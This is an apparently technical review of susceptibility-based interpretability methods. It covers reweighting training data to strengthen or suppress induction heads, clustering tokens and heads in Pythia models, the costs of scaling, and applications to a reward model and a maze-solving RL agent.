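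Susceptibilities, like Fisher traces, are based on random weight changes, so the shared trend in Pythia-1B makes the dominant PC1 in the test model less surprising. Across training, the median rank correlation between two model components was 0.91 for Fisher traces and 0.47 for ablation effects. If every pair had these correlations, PC1 would explain about 91% of the variance in a table of Fisher traces and 47% in a table of ablation effects. These figures describe changes over training, not differences between tokens, but they suggest that a large PC1 may be typical of measurements based on random weight changes, and that ablation may separate model components more clearly.

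The study also gives another reason to worry about the usual sampler, besides its large movements. After adjustment for the Fisher trace and the other controls, the sampler's estimates correlated at 0.50 with B and hardly at all with sensitivity to scaling, the measurement that best predicted the ablation effect. B had a slightly negative correlation with that effect. The estimates therefore mainly reflected how the loss grows far from the trained weights, which is a poor guide to a component's role. A susceptibility is a covariance with the loss on particular tokens, so it could be more specific than these averages, but that isn't a safe assumption.

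Structural inference infers groups from measurements of single heads, which can miss a lot, as the results for the first-layer heads show. One could define a susceptibility for a pair by varying the weights of both heads and subtracting the two separate responses. With the original settings, this would take about 1,500 GPU-hours per seed for the 120 pairs in the test model. Ablating the same pairs on the same texts would take about four GPU-hours, so it would make sense to try ablation first.

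## Testing a component by changing the training data

PC2 separates the induction circuit from the other heads in all four seeds of the test model, and repeated sequences lie at one end of its scores. But this is a correlation, which an error shared by several heads could also produce. Even if the link is real, it doesn't show that training on repeated sequences makes the circuit form. To test that, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the circuit changes too.

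Wang and Murfet make such an intervention in *Patterning* by retraining the model with more or less weight on the tokens at the repeated-sequence end of PC2. If PC2 links these tokens to the induction circuit, extra weight should strengthen the circuit, and removing the tokens should weaken it or prevent it from forming.

### From a desired change to new weights

Let μ be a list with one entry per head, the head's average ⟨φ⟩ under the localized posterior. Let h list the extra weight on each token in the training data, and let X be the table of susceptibilities, which are rates of change of μ. For small changes, and leaving out the constant factor nβ,

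dμ = Xᵀ dh.

In structural inference, researchers use X to see which tokens affect which heads. In patterning, they choose the change dμ they want and solve for dh. There are far more tokens than heads, so many solutions exist, and Wang and Murfet take the one with the smallest sum of squares.

1. Any part of dh that is orthogonal to every column of X has no effect on μ and only makes dh larger. The smallest solution is therefore a combination of the columns, dh = Xc.
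2. Substituting this gives XᵀXc = dμ, so dh = X(XᵀX)⁻¹dμ. The matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of Xᵀ.
3. With the decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, this becomes dh = Σₖ (1/σₖ)(vₖ · dμ)uₖ, where vₖ holds the loadings of component k and σₖuₖ its scores.
4. If the desired change is PC2 itself, dμ = v₂, every other term vanishes because the loadings are orthogonal. What remains is dh = u₂/σ₂.

Each token's weight should therefore change in proportion to its PC2 score. Here is an invented table with two heads, where the aim is to raise the average for head A by 1 and lower the one for head B by 1:

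| | Head A | Head B | PC2 score | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Token 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Changes of 1.5, 0.5, 2 and 0 would have the same effect on both heads, but their sum of squares is 13 times as large.

Because of the factor 1/σₖ, weaker components take more reweighting to change. In the test model, moving μ a given distance along PC2 takes six to seven times as much reweighting as moving it along PC1. The factor can also magnify errors. *Patterning in Practice* warns that even when the estimated table is accurate, its pseudoinverse may be a poor estimate of the true table's pseudoinverse. Targeting a single component avoids most of this problem, because only the direction u₂ matters and researchers can set the strength by trial.

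The prediction that the whole induction circuit will get stronger comes from recognizing the tokens at the negative end of PC2 as repeated sequences. The formula doesn't quite predict this. It describes small changes around a finished model, while the experiment makes large changes and trains new models from scratch. It also predicts μ, which measures how much the loss rises when a head's weights vary, not how well the head copies. And Wang and Murfet computed PC2 from all sixteen heads together, so its loadings are positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. Taken literally, the formula therefore predicts opposite changes in μ for the two halves of the circuit.

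### The reweighting experiment

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in the original model on about 400 million tokens, the amount of text in about 4,000 training steps. This took 7.7 billion forward passes, about 500 times the compute used to train the model. They then weighted each token in the training loss according to its PC2 score. Tokens scoring below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting, and tokens scoring above 0 always got a weight of 1. Between −2 and 0 the weight changed linearly, so a token with a score of −1 got 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2.5.

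This rule only approximates the one from the derivation, which would also change the weights of tokens with positive scores, such as word endings. The cutoff of −2 is also quite extreme. If the columns were standardized, PC2 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the cutoff is more than three standard deviations below zero. A token one standard deviation below zero would keep 70% of its weight even in the strictest setting.

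The researchers trained four models per setting for about 20,000 steps, or roughly five passes over the same text. They used the standard attention scores to track the induction and previous-token heads. The variance shares below come from one model per setting:

| Weight below −2 | Induction heads | Variance share of PC2 | PC2 as a share of what PC1 leaves over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% | 33% |
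| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% | 50% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1 | 2.88% | 52% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger than at weight 1, often three | 2.16% | 52% |

The previous-token heads' average susceptibilities to induction patterns were also about ten times smaller with weight 0 than with weight 1.

These effects are large and in the predicted direction. But induction heads in the original model were still forming until step 17,000, so 20,000 steps may be too few to tell whether a circuit never forms or forms very late.

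The variance share of PC2 is a poor measure of the circuit's strength. It is lower at weight 4 than at weight 1, although the models at weight 4 often have more induction heads. This seems to be because PC1 explains more of the variance at weight 4, since PC2's share of the remainder hardly changes (last column). The fall at weight 0 is clearer because PC2's share of the remainder shrinks too. But *Patterning* doesn't give the loadings for that model, so its PC2 may no longer contrast the same kinds of heads.

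At weight 0, the average susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed, though less than those to induction patterns. At weights 2 and 4, they stayed close to the baseline. On the original training distribution, the model with weight 1 had the lowest loss and the one with weight 0 had the highest. Stronger induction heads therefore didn't make the model better overall, presumably because the extra weight on repeated tokens made it worse at predicting everything else.

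### An experiment that measured μ

In the language model, Wang and Murfet checked attention patterns and susceptibilities but not μ itself. They came closer to testing the formula with small transformers that classify strings of brackets. Two solutions fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets are correctly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. μ has two entries, which correspond to the learning coefficients of the two solutions. According to the theory, raising the coefficient of one solution should make training favour the other.

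The susceptibilities identified strings that would be correctly nested without their last two closing brackets. As predicted, adding many such strings to the training data raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution. All 100 models trained on the new data then learned to count. Their average accuracy on test strings where the two algorithms give different answers was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for models trained on the original data.

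A second set of strings, meant to favour nesting, raised the average to 0.497, but the coefficients fell when they should have risen. The formula gave a useful direction both times but predicted the mechanism correctly only once.

### Would a simpler choice of tokens work as well?

*Patterning* reports no control that reweights random tokens, and none that selects induction tokens by their definition, as repeated pairs, instead of by PC2 score. Without the first control, the results might partly reflect the total weight of the training data. For example, tokens given weight 4 produce larger gradients, which could speed up learning in general.

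Other studies make this unlikely. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters while ignoring the loss on every token that completes a previously seen pair, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. For comparison, they also trained a model that ignored equally many tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, they tested how well each model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens:

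| Tokens left out of the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 93.7% |
| Random tokens | 93.5% |
| Tokens that complete a repeated pair | 13.3% |

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested both removing and repeating training samples. They ranked the samples using influence functions, which estimate how much extra training on a sample would change a given quantity, in this case how strongly one head promotes the token to be copied. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing roughly the top 10% of samples by influence delayed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

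A more serious problem is that *Patterning* doesn't compare its method with plainly defined induction tokens. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying with a rule that needs no susceptibilities and takes almost no compute to apply. In their normally trained model, 12 of 128 heads showed strong induction-style attention, but only one did when they left out repeated pairs. Any score that picks out repeated tokens would probably have produced the weight-0 result in *Patterning*.

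Artificial text generated by simple programs can also strengthen the circuit. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate text with the repetitive structure of the most influential training samples. In the smallest model, adding up to 50,000 of these artificial samples worked better than adding the influential samples themselves, but with 100,000 the influential samples worked better.

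It is therefore unclear whether PC2 scores select better tokens than the plain definition. They might do so, for instance, by giving little weight to repeated phrases that the model could predict without the circuit. One could test this by applying both rules with the same total change in weight and comparing the resulting induction heads, side effects and loss. Reweighting along PC3 by the same amount would also test whether the effect on induction heads is specific to PC2.

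*Patterning in Practice* makes this kind of comparison for a different problem. The aim was to stop a reward model, which scores chatbot answers, from favouring long and heavily formatted ones. Weights based on susceptibilities raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 54.3% on pairs where the better answer was shorter or plainer, and lowered it from 87.6% to 74.0% where the better answer was longer or more formatted. Weights based on length alone overshot, giving 72.0% on the first set of pairs and 46.3% on the second, and reduced performance much more on a separate benchmark. Susceptibilities therefore seem to contain information beyond length in this case. But this was a single run, and the researchers hadn't tuned the strength of the length-only weights, so a milder version might have done better.

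### Intervening on data and on activations

Reweighting the data and ablating a head are both causal tests, but they support different claims:

| | Reweighting training data | Ablating heads |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How much certain tokens count during training | The output of certain heads in a finished model |
| What researchers compare | Separately trained models | One model with and without the heads |
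| Claim it can support | Training on these tokens helps the circuit form | The model needs these heads for the behaviour |
| Suitable control | Other tokens with the same total change in weight | The same number of other heads |

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zero-ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance at predicting artificial token sequences. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

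The reweighting experiment tests PC2's token scores but not its loadings. The results could have been the same even if the current-token head 0:5 had nothing to do with induction. Reweighting also can't easily isolate one head, because heads with similar functions learn from the same text. When Chen and colleagues chose samples for their influence on one induction head, adding or removing those samples also changed the other induction heads.

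The experiment also does not show that any particular tokens are necessary. In the study by Chen and colleagues, models that had missed the most influential samples eventually reached similar induction scores. The scores rose noticeably even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the period when induction heads normally form. Repeated sequences are so common that removing some of them mainly delays the circuit's formation. Preventing it probably requires weakening the signal throughout the data, as the weight-0 setting does.

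The group ablations proposed earlier, with random groups for comparison, would test the loadings directly. If the PC2 loadings correctly identify the heads in the circuit, ablating those heads in a model trained at weight 1 should raise the loss most on tokens with scores below −2.

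## Other per-head measurements and larger models

Researchers could fill the table with measurements other than susceptibilities, because principal component analysis and clustering work on any number measured for every head. Some of these alternatives need no sampling.

### What the columns could hold instead

| Measurement | What two similar heads have in common | What the comparison leaves out |
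|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | They take information from the same positions | What they do with that information |
| Output | They raise and lower the scores of the same tokens | Effects that pass through other heads |
| Response to a slight weakening of the output | Weakening either one hurts the same tokens | Contributions that other heads make redundant |
| Learning coefficient during training | The data constrained their weights to a similar degree at similar times | Which tokens they help to predict |

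Attention patterns are the easiest measurement to collect, since a single run of the model gives them for every head. But they don't show what a head writes, which depends on a separate matrix. The attention patterns of two heads can correlate perfectly even if these matrices are opposite, so that one head promotes the tokens that the other suppresses. Baker and colleagues mention a possible example, anti-induction heads, which suppress repeated sequences and could have the same attention patterns as induction heads.

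The opposite mistake, separating heads in the same circuit, is just as likely because these heads often attend to different positions. For example, a text of ten tokens has 54 attention weights if we leave out the first position, where a head can attend only to itself. If a previous-token head and an induction head each put all their attention on one position at a time, and never on the same one, the correlation between their patterns is −0.2. Clustering by attention would therefore separate these two heads, which are the two halves of the induction circuit.

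*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) gives a real example of this. It studies how protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, detect stretches of a protein that approximately repeat. The researchers clustered the heads in the circuit for this task by features of their attention. In the model ESM-C, this gave three groups: heads that attend at a fixed distance, induction heads, and heads that favour particular amino acids. One standard criterion favoured three groups and another favoured two, and the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret. Clustering helped sort the heads of a known circuit by the jobs they do, but it didn't find the circuit.

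The design closest to structural inference is in *Pruning as a Lens* (2026), which compares heads in two vision transformers by how their attention varies across images. For each head, the researchers recorded the peak attention from the position that collects information about the whole image. They correlated these values across 50,000 images from one dataset and 10,000 from another, then grouped the heads into two to ten clusters. In the smaller model, nearly all heads in the last two layers fell into the same cluster. The clusters were only weakly separated, no number of clusters stood out, and the membership of some clusters changed with the dataset, so the researchers interpret them as tendencies rather than sharply defined groups. Depth also dominated the joint table of susceptibilities in the test model, where PC2 separated the two layers.

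Other studies have similar limits. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) measures the distance between two heads as one minus the correlation of their attention profiles, and merges groups until the average distance between them exceeds 0.50. Because the limit applies to the average, heads in one cluster need not all resemble each other. For example, if A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C has correlations of 0.65 with A and 0.40 with B, C joins them at an average distance of 0.475, even though its distance from B is 0.60. The paper compares the largest clusters with templates, such as one for repetition, and cautions that these matches don't amount to "independent predictive validation". *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) judges its clusters by inspection and finds signs that some heads combine several behaviours, which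 makes them hard to assign to one group.

None of these clusterings recovered a circuit from attention alone that an intervention then confirmed. Attention patterns are good for recognizing familiar types of heads, such as previous-token heads, but two heads of the same type can belong to different circuits.

#### Outputs and small perturbations

A head's output is a vector, so researchers must reduce it to a single number to put it in this kind of table. One natural choice is how much the output adds to the next token's score. Two induction heads should look similar by this measure, but a previous-token head would probably look different from them. It contributes mainly by helping an induction head find the right position, and its direct effect on the score may be close to zero.

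*DeAR* (2026) uses words to describe the outputs of heads in the last four layers of a vision-language model, such as "a wavy pattern" or "photo taken in Tokyo, Japan". Clustering produced 12 groups of concepts, including animals, locations and photographic styles. The paper also scores how specialized each head is and classes heads with intermediate scores as mixed, which shows overlap that assigning every head to exactly one group would hide.

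Small perturbations avoid the problem with indirect effects. The researcher slightly weakens a head's output and measures the slope, the rate at which the loss on each token changes. As in attribution patching, this estimates the effect of removing the head. Later layers run as usual on the slightly weakened output, so a previous-token head and the induction head that depends on it should both have large slopes on repeated tokens. Estimating the slopes takes only one extra run of the model per head, about as much compute as ablation. In Pythia-1B, a similar measure of sensitivity to scaling predicted ablation effects well. The principal component analysis proposed earlier for ablation effects could therefore use slopes too, with a gentler intervention. But, like single ablations, the slopes would miss redundant heads.

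#### Learning-coefficient curves

The local learning coefficient gives each head a curve over training instead of a value for each token. Wang and colleagues clustered these curves with K-means, which sorts them into a chosen number of groups so that each curve is as close as possible to its group's average. In layer 1, the clustering identified the induction heads in every seed.

The curves seem to reflect how much a head has to memorize. In layer 1, heads with higher coefficients tended to memorize more common token sequences, while those with lower coefficients, such as the induction heads, could be described by simple rules. Two heads can therefore have the same curve after memorizing different phrases. K-means also compares the curves point by point, so it can separate two heads that develop at the same time but have coefficients of different sizes. Like the groups from attention patterns,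 these groups are types of heads. Finding them requires checkpoints saved throughout training.

### A structure outside the first three components

The choice of analysis still matters when the columns contain susceptibilities. UMAP, the method that revealed the spacing fin, starts from the same sixteen-column table as principal component analysis. It finds each token's nearest neighbours in the sixteen dimensions, then arranges the tokens in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. It preserves local groupings well, but the distances between groups and their apparent densities can be misleading.

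To rule out artefacts, Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and dismissed any feature that didn't appear in every version. The fin appeared in all of them. At step 9,000 of training, it was a separate cluster of spaces that followed other spaces. By step 17,500, it had joined one end of the main body of tokens, and it later joined the other end.

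In a plot of the first three principal components, the same tokens are in the middle of a dense cluster. A nonlinear method may therefore be necessary, but UMAP also has the advantage of using all sixteen columns. Wang and colleagues suggest that the missing information is in PC4 and later components. They also found that the average susceptibilities shift as the run of preceding spaces gets longer, which suggests that a linear direction in the table captures at least part of the fin. Predicting the run's length from a weighted sum of the sixteen columns would show how much of the structure is linear.

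It is also unclear whether the fin reflects counting. After a hundred spaces, another space is almost certain, so the length of a run is closely related to how predictable the next token is. A model that only became more confident after each space might order the tokens the same way. Comparing tokens with the same loss that follow runs of different lengths would help separate the two explanations. The fin may also depend on the tokenizer, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because one that merged long runs of spaces into single tokens would leave far fewer space tokens to count.

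### The clusters in Pythia-14M

*Towards Spectroscopy* finds groups of tokens without relying on a picture. Its data from Pythia-14M has one column per attention head and one row per token, with 60,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, or 780,000 rows in total. Before looking for groups, the paper standardizes the columns and subtracts each row's mean.

1. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones.
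2. Pick a token at random. Consider a random walk along the links that jumps back to this token with a probability of 0.001 at each step, and rank the other tokens by how often the walk visits them.
3. Go down the ranking and cut it off where the tokens so far form the best-separated group.
4. If the group contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, treat them all as part of the main body and set them aside. If it contains fewer than 20, set aside only the starting token. Otherwise, record the group as a cluster and set aside its members.
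5. Repeat until less than 0.1% of the tokens are left to start from.

Step 3 measures separation by conductance. For a group that is small compared with the whole, this is

conductance = (total strength of links that leave the group) / (total strength of all links from its members).

If the links from a group's members have a total strength of 200, and links leading outside the group account for 30 of that, the conductance is 30/200, or 0.15. A small random set of tokens has a conductance close to one, because nearly all the tokens' neighbours are outside the set.

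The procedure found 510 clusters, which often separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk belongs to one of two clusters when it means multiplication and to another when it marks italics. Slashes in fractions, dates and web addresses are also in different clusters. Conversely, "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. These examples show that susceptibilities depend on a token's role in context, not only on its identity.

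A language model wrote the descriptions of the clusters, and the researchers reviewed them. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters and found that, in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but people can find themes in many collections of text. It would help to know how often reviewers who hadn't seen the descriptions agreed on the themes.

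#### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers compared their clusters with published sparse autoencoder features for Pythia-70M. A cluster matched a feature if the feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens but not on tokens from randomly chosen other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature.

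This supports the claim that the clusters capture something real, since the two methods use very different measurements. But some matches may be easy to get. For example, any feature that detects underscores will match a cluster that contains only underscores, whatever the model does with them. The comparison would be more informative if it reported the match rate separately for clusters with several different tokens. A low match rate wouldn't necessarily count against the clusters, because the features come from a larger model and several can be active on one token, whereas each token belongs to at most one cluster.

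#### The same clusters in larger models

The researchers also measured the conductance of the Pythia-14M clusters using susceptibilities from larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, it stayed significantly below one, compared with about one for random sets. The clusters therefore aren't peculiar to one small model. However, all the models learned from the same text with the same tokenizer, so they could respond to the same patterns through quite different mechanisms.

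When the researchers searched for clusters directly in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358, fewer than in smaller models, although larger models have presumably learned more patterns. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more columns, and that responses to many patterns may blur together.

### From clusters of tokens to circuits

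The 510 clusters are groups of tokens (rows), whereas a circuit would be a group of heads (columns). Tokens belong to the same cluster because all the heads, taken together, respond to them in a similar way. The clusters don't show which heads matter for those tokens or whether any of the heads exchange information. Pythia-14M also has far fewer than 510 heads, so many clusters must involve the same heads in different proportions.

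*Towards Spectroscopy* describes networks of linked clusters, but the links come from the text and don't show that the model has corresponding circuits. The paper links one cluster to another if tokens from the first often appear in the contexts of the second. In web pages, for example, there are separate clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. A closing tag must match an opening tag in any valid web page, whether or not the model has a circuit that keeps track of this.

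The clusters could still help with finding circuits, because ablation and patching need a behaviour to test, and each cluster provides one. *Towards Spectroscopy* notes that other researchers have already clustered tokens by the gradients of their losses and then searched for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features that handle each cluster. With susceptibilities, one could average the rows of a cluster, pick out the heads with the most unusual values, and ablate those heads together. If they form a circuit for the cluster's pattern, the loss should rise more on that cluster than on other clusters, and more than it does after ablating random heads. Doing this for each cluster would test hundreds of predictions, instead of the two or three that the components of the small model provide.

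### The cost of larger models

Baker and colleagues report costs of about $2,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-410M and $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Each model has 384 heads, so the cost per head is roughly $5 and $13, respectively. Larger models have more heads, and each head costs more. Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads, so if the cost per head grows in proportion to the number of parameters, one checkpoint would cost about $66,000. Baker and colleagues write that analysing a series of checkpoints usually costs about as much as training the model.

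They also suggest measuring only some of the heads. This is reasonable for tracking a model's overall development but risky for finding circuits, because a sample could easily include an induction head and leave out the previous-token heads that feed it.

More careful sampling would take even more compute. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, the sampler took 55 steps between draws for Pythia-14M and 160 for Pythia-1.4B, so four chains of 100 draws needed 64,000 steps for each head of the larger model. The study ran Pythia-1.4B on 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours. The compute formula given earlier assumes about one training step per draw, so it would greatly underestimate the compute needed for this sampling.

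Principal component analysis alone is unlikely to be enough for larger models, and money is also an obstacle. Baker and colleagues consider it an open question whether more sophisticated analysis will find more complex structure.

### A reward model with 9 billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice*, the largest application so far, computes susceptibilities for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Its observables are losses on parts of a benchmark (three in one version, fifteen in the other) rather than measurements of individual heads. This takes less computation because all the observables can share one set of draws in which the whole model varies, whereas a table of heads needs separate draws for each head.

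Over five seeds, the reweighting described earlier raised accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter or plainer from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but barely changed on code, from 29.1% to 29.4%. The weights for the training examples also worked in Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, without any new sampling.

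There was also a serious side effect on requests that a chatbot should answer. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on pairs where the better answer was longer or more formatted. The researchers traced this to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and intervening on those pairs supported this explanation. Susceptibilities can therefore give useful, testable information about training data in a fairly large model. But without a column for each head, the analysis can't identify which parts of the model contribute to the preference for long answers.

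### Reinforcement-learning agents

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent is a mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. Its network has no attention heads, so the six columns are three convolutional blocks, two fully connected layers and the output layer. Each row is a starting position of the mouse and the cheese. During training, the agent first moves up or left at random, then learns to go to the top-left corner, where the cheese often is, and finally learns to go to the cheese wherever it is.

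In one run, PC1 explained 91% of the variance in the second phase, with loadings of 0.82 and 0.55 on the first two convolutional blocks and at most 0.11 on everything else. The columns can't have been standardized. With six standardized columns, PC1 would have an eigenvalue of 5.46, and the first column's variance would be at least 0.82² × 5.46, or about 3.7, instead of 1. PC1 therefore mostly identifies the parts of the network with the largest susceptibilities. It makes sense that these are the first convolutional blocks, since the agent has just begun to use what it sees, but this isn't evidence that the blocks form a circuit.

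The rows were more informative. In the first phase, the researchers noticed thin streaks in a plot of the susceptibilities. They consisted of positions where the cheese was right next to the top-left corner and the mouse was along the top row or the left wall. To test whether these positions helped the agent reach the final phase, they removed them from training:

| Starting positions removed | Runs that reached the final phase |
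|---|---|
| None | 96 of 105 |
| Other positions, as a control | 89 of 100 |
| The streaks | 67 of 100 |

This experiment causally tests a pattern that the researchers first saw in the susceptibilities, and it includes the kind of control that the reweighting experiment in *Patterning* lacked. But both experiments test the role of the data, not a grouping of the network's parts.

When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, no direction should have been special. Yet in 79.2% of 101 seeds, the susceptibilities set apart one or two of the four possible directions from the cheese to the mouse, and which ones varied from seed to seed. Elliott and colleagues also steered the agent by changing the network's activations, and found it harder to steer the agent away from those directions. The asymmetry therefore seems to be a real feature of each network, but a rule that accepts only structure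 found in every seed would reject it.

### A missing test in a larger model

None of these applications compares groups of heads with a known circuit in a larger model. Ji and colleagues point out that researchers had applied learning coefficients and susceptibilities to models with up to 9 billion parameters, but had no independently identified mechanism at that scale. Their bracket circuit in Pythia-1B now provides one. Measuring susceptibilities for the model's 128 heads would cost roughly $700 to $1,700 with the usual sampler, at $5 to $13 per head. Researchers could then check whether any component, or any cluster of tokens that contains closing brackets, distinguishes the circuit's heads from the rest.
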